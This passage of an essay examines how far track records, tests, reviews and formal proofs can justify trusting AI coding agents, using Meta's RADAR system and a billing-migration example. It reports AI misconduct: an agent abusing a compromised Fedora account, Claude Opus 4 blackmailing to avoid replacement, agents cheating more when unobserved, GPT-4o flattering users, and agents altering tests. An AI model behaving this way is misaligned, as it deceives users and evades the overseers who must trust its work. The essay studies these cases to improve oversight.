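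Jia Tan made hundreds of changes over more than two years, and most of them seem to have been sound. The record was an accurate guide to skill, but Jia Tan apparently wanted a good name only for the access it brought. The future business in Klein and Leffler's condition was therefore worth nothing, while the gain from cheating could have been enormous. The person behind Jia Tan could also stop using the name after cheating, whereas a builder who cheats has to go on living under the same one.

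Apache's reassurance that mistakes are reversible doesn't help much against an intruder. A project can restore its old code in minutes, but it can't undo what the intruder has already done on other people's computers. Projects should therefore ask for more than a good record before letting one person publish a new version alone.

People can also keep trusting an account after its owner has lost control of it. In May 2026, a member of the testing team at Fedora, a Linux project, noticed what looked like an unsupervised AI agent using an existing contributor's account. The owner replied that the credentials had been compromised, It's FOSS reported. According to *AI agent runs amok in Fedora and elsewhere*, from the news site LWN, the agent had reassigned bug reports, made up unhelpful replies and persuaded maintainers to accept questionable code into Fedora's installer. Fedora then revoked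 the account's group privileges.

Some projects now want a personal recommendation before they look at a stranger's code. In February 2026, the programmer Mitchell Hashimoto released Vouch, a tool for this purpose, in response to a flood of worthless AI-generated changes. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) writes that people can't contribute until someone vouches for them, and that a project can also block bad contributors by denouncing them. Vouch would keep out most careless strangers, but probably not Jia Tan, because any maintainer would have been glad to recommend such a contributor.

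### How Meta lets automated changes through

Large companies have to decide how far to trust authors that aren't people. In 2026, engineers at Meta described RADAR, a system that reviews low-risk code changes and can approve them without a human reviewer. Each change goes through a series of stages, and if it fails at any stage, it goes to a person.

The early stages sort changes by source and apply fixed eligibility rules. A machine-learning model then estimates how likely each change is to cause trouble. An AI reviewer reads the code, and automatic checks must pass before the change is merged.

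An automated source, such as a program that deletes unused code, must have had a clean history for 60 days before its changes are eligible for RADAR. Daily caps limit how many changes can go through. RADAR excludes code that falls under financial-reporting law, however good the source's record. At a publicly traded company, that could easily include a billing migration.

A record of 60 clean days is stronger evidence if the source made many changes in that time. By the sampling formula, 300 changes without a fault support a fault rate below 1% with 95% confidence, while ten support only a rate below 26%. The cap partly compensates for this uncertainty by limiting the damage if a source with a good record goes wrong. At 50 changes a day, the source can make at most 100 bad changes in two days.

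RADAR had reviewed 535,000 changes by the time Meta described it. Changes that went through it were reversed at one third the rate of other changes and caused production incidents (failures in the live service) at one fiftieth the rate.

These ratios don't measure how many defects the AI reviewer catches, because RADAR selects changes that were already unlikely to cause trouble. Suppose one in 50,000 low-risk changes would cause an incident without any review, compared with one in 1,000 other changes. RADAR could then approve every low-risk change unread and still have one fiftieth the incident rate. Meta's figures do show that RADAR can pick out changes that rarely cause incidents, which frees reviewers for riskier ones.

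Meta could measure that by sending a random half of the eligible changes to human reviewers and comparing the results. If incidents are as rare as one in 50,000 changes, even 535,000 changes would produce only about eleven, too few for a precise comparison. Planting known defects in eligible changes would give an answer much sooner.

### Why a record can predict an AI agent well

RADAR relies on the first kind of trust, which is based on prediction. Concern for reputation doesn't motivate a program that deletes unused code or, as far as anyone knows, an AI agent. So, as with legal liability, the pressure has to fall on the companies behind the agent. A developer with millions of customers has a lot of future business to lose, and a public failure may put off buyers of every copy. But customers can punish only the failures they notice and trace to the agent, and wrong merges may go unnoticed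 for a year.

An agent's record can still be better evidence than a contractor's references. The contractor chose which clients the manager could phone, and a client who never noticed that the contractor damaged their data may still recommend them. The manager can also have an agent repeat the merging step 300 times on old data for which the right answers are known, while a contractor who does six migrations a year would need 50 years to complete 300.

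An agent can run on the same model weights (the numbers a model learned in training) in every trial and in the real job. A contractor gets tired, falls ill or sends a junior colleague, but an agent with the same weights, instructions and tools remains the same worker. It also has no last job before retirement, when its reputation would stop mattering.

The manager can plant tests as well. One trial might include two different customers named Maria Lopez. Another might include a balance that can't be matched, to see whether the agent admits it. To be tested this way, a human contractor would have to do weeks of unpaid work on fake data, and would probably refuse.

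All of this takes many runs, because agents with identical settings still vary from run to run. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues, 2026) traces part of this variation to ambiguous instructions.

### When the worker changes but the name does not

An agent's track record has to belong to its whole configuration, including the model, instructions, tools and time limit. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (Wiedmann, Girrbach and colleagues, 2026) tested agents that tried to use specialist software on four scientific tasks, with 432 combinations of settings for each task. Among genuine attempts, about 54% of the variation in scores was between repeated runs of the same configuration. Of the settings, the information the agent received had the largest effect, larger than the time limit or the size of the model.

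Wiedmann and colleagues compared three sizes of one family of models, so switching to another company's model might matter more. Even so, a manager who reuses a well-tested agent with shorter instructions may in effect be hiring a new worker. Asking the agents to check their answers hardly changed how they checked, but giving them a dedicated checking tool changed it substantially. Rabanser and colleagues found that some models did noticeably worse when the same instructions were reworded.

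A product can keep its name while the model behind it changes. *On the Use of Agentic Coding* (2025) examined 567 pull requests that developers generated with Claude Code in 157 open-source projects, and found that the projects accepted about 84% of them. Anthropic has replaced the models behind Claude Code several times since then, so the figure describes models that customers no longer get. Acceptance is also a weak measure of quality, since reviewers miss many defects. A newer model isn't necessarily more consistent. Rabanser and colleagues found that smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones.

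An agent's performance can change even when its model stays the same. In September 2025, Anthropic reported that three faults in the systems that run its models had made some of Claude's answers worse over several weeks. In the worst hour, one fault affected 16% of requests to one model. A client who had tested the agent in July would not have seen this decline in the results.

The simplest defense is to keep a private set of trial jobs and rerun them after every update. Rabanser and colleagues recommend repeating tests over time because the databases and tools around an agent change too. They also suggest requiring minimum scores before moving an agent from a trial to real use. The agent should have to reach those scores again after an update, much as a new source at Meta has to complete 60 clean days.

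Testing again doesn't help if the next job is of a different kind. An agent may have migrated 300 well-kept databases without a mistake and still ruin one in which clerks have typed refunds into the address field. People have this problem too, but a good contractor who sees something strange may slow down and ask. The manager should count only the past jobs that resemble the new one. If only 20 of the 300 do, they support a failure rate below about 14%, not the 1% that all 300 would support.

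### Agents that behave better in tests

A trial job predicts how an agent will do real work only if the agent behaves the same way in both, and many models can tell the two apart. In 2025, Needham and colleagues asked models whether records of conversations and tasks came from tests or from real use. On a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect sorting scores 1, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 and people scored 0.92, though stronger models have appeared since then.

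Recognizing a test is a problem if it changes what the agent does. In an experiment Anthropic published in June 2025, Claude Opus 4 had the opportunity to blackmail a fictional executive to avoid being replaced. It did so in 55% of the runs where it said the situation was real and 6.5% of those where it said it was being tested. The experiment didn't assign these beliefs to the model, so the two groups of runs may have differed in other ways.

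The test of Claude Fable 5.2 described earlier is better evidence of cause and effect, because the researcher controlled whether the agent was told about the test. The agent cheated 34% of the time with ordinary instructions and 7% of the time when told. If those rates held more widely, a manager who ran 100 trials that the agent recognized would see about seven cases of cheating, then about 34 in the next 100 real jobs. Running more trials would make the manager more confident in the 7% figure without bringing it closer to the rate on real jobs.

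People also behave better when they know someone is watching, which is one reason employers value references from past jobs above a day's trial. The same preference makes sense for agents. The most useful record comes from real jobs that someone picks at random after delivery and then checks. The manager can also build trials from copies of real jobs instead of invented data, keeping flaws such as misspelled names and abandoned tables. An agent that can't distinguish trials from real work has no basis for treating them differently, though neither method guarantees that it can't.

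### One flaw in every copy

Copies of one agent can fail together, which is a problem for clients as well as insurers. If a company uses 40 copies of an agent to move the billing systems of its 40 branches, the agent's good record describes only one worker, and any flaw in that worker may affect every branch at once.

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind most conversations in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users and agreed with them far too readily. OpenAI tests candidate models on mathematics, coding and chat before release, and has its own experts spend time talking to them. The new version's test results generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried it seemed to like it, but some of the experts had felt that its behavior was slightly off.

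Willison (2025) considers OpenAI's biggest mistake to be trusting the favorable numbers over those experts. OpenAI began to withdraw the update within days, but it had already reached users all over the world. They could not have anticipated the new version's faults from their years of experience with ChatGPT.

Shared flaws can also stay hidden much longer. Suppose an agent misreads a date format that one in a thousand old billing systems uses. In 300 trials on randomly chosen systems, the format has a 74% chance of never appearing, so the agent will probably have a perfect record. If a company's 40 branches all use that format, all 40 migrations will go wrong. The trials correctly showed that failures are rare across all systems, but they didn't measure how often the agent fails on systems like this company's.

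The company can limit the damage by migrating one branch first and waiting until its accountants have closed the month before starting on the others. A human contractor's success at the first branch would mostly be evidence about that contractor, but if identical agents migrate similar branches, the first success is evidence about all 40, as long as nobody updates the agent in the meantime.

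## How checking effort grows with the length of the work

Migrating one branch first gives the company one migration to check instead of 40. That check still takes longer for a six-week job than for a one-day job, and how much longer depends on the checking method.

Suppose the company next has an AI agent rewrite its billing software, a job it estimates at six weeks of human work, and the agent changes 60,000 lines of code. That line count is assumed but plausible. Ferris and Bonilla (2026), in *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software*, cite a developer whose weekly output grew from a few hundred lines to between 10,000 and 20,000 with coding agents.

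In Wagner's survey, formal inspection of code took a median of 11.15 staff-hours per thousand lines, including preparation and meetings. At that rate, inspecting the 60,000 lines would take 669 hours, or about 17 person-weeks. The lowest and highest rates in the survey give 400 and 1,320 hours. At the median detection rate, the inspectors would still miss 70% of the defects. These studies all date from 2006 or earlier and measured code that people wrote, so applying their results to an agent's code is another assumption.

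Few companies have that much reviewing time. *What are code reviews even for?* (Houck, 2026) describes research finding that developers would ideally spend about 7% of their time on code review. That is 2.8 hours of a 40-hour week, so 40 developers would need six weeks to inspect this one project. Reading the code a second time is less productive. In one experiment in Wagner's survey, the first inspection found 46% of the defects and the second found 21%, while the number found per hour fell from 0.82 to 0.53.

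### What grows and what hardly does

The table compares the six-week job with a one-day job of 2,000 lines. It assumes that the agent delivers code in 100-line changes and that the company spends one day inspecting each week's work. It also assumes that writing acceptance tests takes two hours per requirement, with two requirements in the one-day job and 40 in the six-week job.

| Check | One-day job | Six-week job |
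|---|---|---|
| Inspecting every line | 22 hours | 669 hours |
| Inspecting a random sample of changes | 22 hours (all 20 changes) | 66 hours (59 of 600 changes) |
| Inspecting each stage | 8 hours | 48 hours |
| Writing acceptance tests | 4 hours | 80 hours |

The reading needed to check a program can grow faster than its number of lines because its parts affect each other. If each day's work produces one component, a week produces five components and ten possible pairs, while six weeks produce 30 components and 435 pairs. Six times as much work therefore creates more than 43 times as many pairs that could conflict. Good design prevents most of this growth. If each component connects to only four others, the six-week project has 60 connections to check, six times as many as the one-week project.

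As in auditing, the size of a random sample barely needs to grow with the length of the job. If 59 randomly sampled changes contain no faults, a company can be 95% confident that the fault rate is below 5%, whether the job has 600 changes or 6,000. But a 5% fault rate means 30 faulty changes in the shorter job and 300 in the longer one. A company that can tolerate only 30 faulty changes, however long the job, has to sample about 600 of the 6,000.

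Automated tests take little effort to rerun, so most of the work is deciding what the software should do and writing that down. That work grows with the number of requirements, not the number of lines of code.

A warranty takes about as long to write for a six-week job as for a one-day job, although it has to cover a larger loss. But building a track record of 59 clean trials takes 59 days' worth of agent work for the one-day job and 1,770 for the six-week job. Short trials are a poor substitute for long ones because an agent with a 1% chance of a serious mistake each day gets through one day safely 99% of the time, but gets through 30 days only 74% of the time.

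### Is longer work harder to verify?

In a long job, later work builds on early mistakes. If an agent decides in the first week that every customer has one address, it may then write the invoices, tax rules and payment reminders on that assumption. By the sixth week, that decision has caused a dozen defects. Wagner cites a company where correcting a mistake in the requirements took 0.05 staff-days during requirements analysis and 0.58 during system testing, nearly twelve times as long. An agent can easily redo the code, but people then have to check it again.

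Reviewers can also lose track of what the principal and the agent agreed. Farrag (2026), in *The Elephant-Goldfish Model for software design review*, tested this by planting nine defects in each of 47 design documents. Each document came with an invented conversation in which a developer settled the design with an AI model. An AI reviewer who saw only the document noticed 62% of the agreed decisions that were missing from it. The same model noticed 95% when it also saw the conversation.

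Some defects contradicted a requirement that appeared only in the conversation. In one, the developer had asked for commands to expire after 60 seconds, but the document specified five minutes. There were 141 such defects, and the reviewer went through each document three times, which gave it 423 chances to catch one. Without the conversation, it caught a defect only once, as expected, since Farrag had excluded any that were detectable from the document. With the conversation, it caught one 416 times. The conversation made almost no difference to how often the reviewer caught defects that were visible in the document.

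AI models planted the defects and judged the reviews, so the exact figures are somewhat uncertain. The conversations were also only about 2,000 words long. With conversations of about 10,000 words, the reviewer still found 92% of the missing decisions, but the log of a six-week job would be far longer. The company should therefore have the agent keep a short list of agreed decisions and give it to every reviewer.

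On the other hand, a large piece of work often produces something that people can run and compare with a known result. The 1995 proof of Fermat's Last Theorem was 129 pages long, and mathematicians needed months to verify it. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) describes how Claude, working largely on its own for 11 days, wrote a proof of 13 million lines in the language Lean. The new proof is much longer but much easier to verify, because a computer can check every step.

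The agents also needed a way to keep early mistakes from spreading. According to DAPLab (2026), a Columbia University group that works on such tools, early attempts failed without a shared tree of statements linked by Lean proofs. The finished tree includes 29,500 intermediate theorems, and later steps can rely on earlier ones that Lean has already checked.

The billing software has no such proof, but the company can run last year's invoices through it and compare the results with what customers paid. A one-day change to how refunds are rounded can be harder to verify than the whole system, because it might affect none of those invoices, and then only a careful reader would catch a mistake in it.

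Comparing results works only for what people can observe. Ferris and Bonilla studied a healthcare platform that coding agents built over six months for an operator with no formal software training. The operator could check a scheduling page by using it, but had to rely on automated monitors for backups and audits. Several monitors checked that steps in the backup process had happened, but not that anyone could restore the data. One audit stopped running without raising an alarm. A report left checks that returned no result out of its pass rate. Another monitor treated a long job as a failure and kept trying to repair it, which disrupted the service.

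This is a single case, and nobody counted the missed defects. Still, it suggests that the length of a job matters less than whether someone can compare the result with independent evidence. For the billing rewrite, the company should restore a backup itself, because the backup could fail even if every invoice matches.

### Where to put human checkpoints

Constant supervision takes a lot of time too. If the agent asks for permission 50 times a day and each answer takes two minutes, the answers take 50 hours over six weeks, about as long as six full days of inspection. *Agent-Native Applications* (2026) warns that people review less well when requests come too often or under time pressure. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) says that people can't approve every action in a long job and should make decisions at set points, chosen by how risky the action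 is and how hard it is to reverse.

*When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) points out that even with fewer approvals, someone still has to set the agent's permissions beforehand, keep evidence during the job and check the result afterward. It recommends checkpoints before important changes that are hard to reverse, when uncertainty is high, and when an action affects people other than the person who delegated the task.

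The billing rewrite should have three checkpoints: after the agent has planned how to store customer records but before other code depends on that plan, before it converts real records, and before the first invoices go out. A fixed weekly inspection could miss all three. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) adds that each request to a person should contain a question they can answer in one line, the options, a recommendation and the reason the system can't decide by itself.

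An agent may also change its plan between checkpoints. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (2026) describes extra reviews for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, that check for choices the instructions left open, changes of plan that need approval, and conclusions the evidence doesn't support. On five research tasks based on known problems, Codex disclosed the key issues to the user only with these reviews. These five selected tasks show that the method can work, but they don't measure how often it would.

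### A cheaper plan for the 60,000 lines

The company could combine checkpoints, tests, selective reading and sampling instead of inspecting every line. To compare the costs, assume that:

- the agent would leave 600 defects, or ten per thousand lines, if nobody intervened
- six one-day checkpoints prevent 60 of them by catching early mistakes
- acceptance tests find 35% of the remaining defects, the average Jones gives
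- the riskiest tenth of the code contains 40% of the defects that survive the tests
- readers find 30% of the defects in the code they inspect

| Step | Staff-hours | Defects prevented or found | Defects left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six checkpoints | 48 | 60 | 540 |
| Acceptance tests | 80 | 189 | 351 |
| Reading the riskiest 6,000 lines | 67 | 42 | 309 |
| Reading 59 random changes from the rest | 66 | 7 | 302 |
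| Planting errors to measure the readers | 20 | 0 | 302 |
| Total | 281 | 298 | 302 |

The checkpoints catch misunderstandings before more code depends on them. They leave most ordinary coding errors, because nobody reads much code at a checkpoint.

The acceptance tests catch wrong results in cases that the testers thought of. Someone other than the agent should write them, and the agent shouldn't be able to change them. The software engineer Addy Osmani warns in *Agentic Code Review* (2026) that an agent may change what a program does and then alter the test to match. The testers should also check the tests. The operator in Ferris and Bonilla's study recreated failures to confirm that the tests detected them.

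Selective reading is meant to find faults that tests are unlikely to reveal, such as a way for one customer to open another's invoices. The reviewers would start with payments, access rights and anything that deletes data. They can still miss faults there, and they won't see any in the code they skipped as low-risk.

The random sample turns up only seven defects, but the company can use it to estimate how many remain if it knows what share its readers miss. Suppose it plants 50 errors in a copy of the code and the readers find 15, or 30%. The company can then estimate from the seven real defects that the sample contained about 23, and that the 540 changes outside the riskiest tenth contained about 210. Chance alone could put this estimate anywhere from about 85 to 440, so it is rough, but it can still show that the code the company classed as low-risk isn't safe.

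The plan takes 281 hours, or seven person-weeks, and leaves 302 defects. Inspecting every line takes 669 hours and leaves 420. Adding the acceptance tests to a full inspection would leave 273 defects but take 749 hours, which is 468 more hours than the plan for 29 fewer defects.

Under less favorable assumptions, where the checkpoints prevent nothing and the tests find only 15% of the defects (the low end of Jones's range), the plan leaves about 439 defects. That is slightly more than a full inspection alone would leave, but the plan takes well under half the effort. Under either set of assumptions, at least half the defects remain, so the company should still start with one branch and keep the old system available.

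### Should people still read every line?

Under this plan, people read about a fifth of the code. Monperrus (2026), in *The End of Code Review*, goes further, arguing that human review is no longer necessary for checking software and that agents can serve every purpose of review faster and at lower cost. Monperrus also argues that requiring people to review everything agents write neither gives meaningful assurance nor keeps up with the volume.

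The engineer John Allspaw replies that an experienced reviewer who can't understand a change has already found a problem. In *There is more to code review than (automatable) detection*, Allspaw (2026) doubts that an AI model can give the same warning, since it can always process the code. Houck also defends human review, because it spreads knowledge and teaches junior engineers, but wants AI to do the routine checks so that people can concentrate on decisions that need judgment.

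Rachel Laycock, chief technology officer of the consulting firm Thoughtworks, shares Houck's aims but thinks review comes too late to achieve them. In *Maybe We Shouldn't Be Reviewing All This Code* (2026), she recommends that engineers design and program together, then review only exceptional changes, such as major changes to the architecture, changes that affect security, and code the team isn't confident about.

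Osmani used to advise developers to read every line of AI-generated code. *The Code Nobody Reads* (Osmani, 2026) now advises that every change needs some review and a person who is responsible for the decision to ship it. Anthropic's Claude Code team has a similar policy, which combines automated checks, AI reviews and human approval based on risk, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Outlines its AI-Powered Code Review Process for Claude Code* (2026).

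Many teams already leave code unread without having decided to. Osmani cites a report by the analytics company Faros AI in which the number of changes merged without any review rose by 31% as teams adopted AI. Teams with disciplined practices fared no better than others on the report's measures. An explicit policy would at least let a team choose which code to leave unread.

Monperrus is right that mandatory inspection doesn't scale. An inspection that takes 669 hours and misses 70% of the defects is a poor use of engineers' time. It is much less certain that agents can replace every human reader, because an AI reviewer can miss the same defects as the agent that wrote the code. None of these essays compares how many defects go undetected with and without human reading. After a six-week job, the company also needs someone who understands the billing software well enough to repair it when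 the agent can't. Having engineers read the riskiest parts and a random sample helps with both problems.

### Proofs that don't require trust in the author

A formal proof can cover every line of a program without anyone reading the code. Someone first writes a specification, a mathematical statement of what the program must do. A person or an AI model then writes a proof that the program satisfies it. A small program called a proof checker tests each step, so the principal has to trust the checker but not the author. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, explains that this suits AI models because if a model invents a false step, the checker rejects the proof and the model has to try again.

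Such proofs used to be too expensive for most software. Verifying seL4, the core of an operating system, took 20 person-years. In October, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) presented a project in which Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. Anthropic ran the project with Theorem, a formal verification company.

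The libraries already had fuzz tests, which feed a program large numbers of generated inputs to see if it crashes. According to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian news report, the researchers automatically converted these tests into specifications. Claude then wrote about 180 million lines of proof and found hundreds of bugs that the fuzz tests had missed. At Wagner's median rate, people would need about 1,000 working years to inspect that many lines, while a proof checker checks them automatically.

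A proof covers every input within its limits, while a fuzz test tries only some. Claude's proofs cover 239 entry points to the libraries, for inputs under 64 megabytes, on a mathematical model of one type of processor and the Linux operating system, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026). Within these limits, the programs can't crash, misuse memory or fail the checks built into the tests.

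A program can meet its specification and still charge every customer twice. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) notes that logic bugs, in which software breaks the unwritten rules for how it should behave, rarely cause failures that automated tools detect. In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026), who work for a verification company, write that as proofs have become easier to produce, the bottleneck has moved to specifying and modeling what the software should do.

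Proving a program correct does not rule out every bug. On kirancodes.me, a programmer describes having Claude test a compression program overnight without telling it that the code had been proved correct in Lean. In 105 million runs, Claude found no memory errors in the program's own code, according to jmason.ie (2026). It did find two bugs outside the proof. One could make the program unusable, which the specification had not ruled out. The other was in the software that runs Lean programs, and the proof depended on that software being correct.

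Human effort can stay almost constant when one specification covers many tasks. In Theorem's *lf-lean*, an AI system translated material from one proof language to another, and every translation had to meet the same requirement, which was to preserve the original's meaning. Theorem reports that this was 350 times faster than manual verification. Fermat's Last Theorem is an even more favorable case, since its statement fits on one line however long the proof is. The billing software in this example, however, has 40 requirements, and someone has to write each one precisely.

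The company could ask the agent to prove that no payment disappears and that every invoice goes to exactly one customer. An agent that merged the two Maria Lopezes could still give valid proofs of both. To rule out that mistake, the specification would have to state which old records belong to the same person, and nobody at the company knows that for all 212,000 customers.
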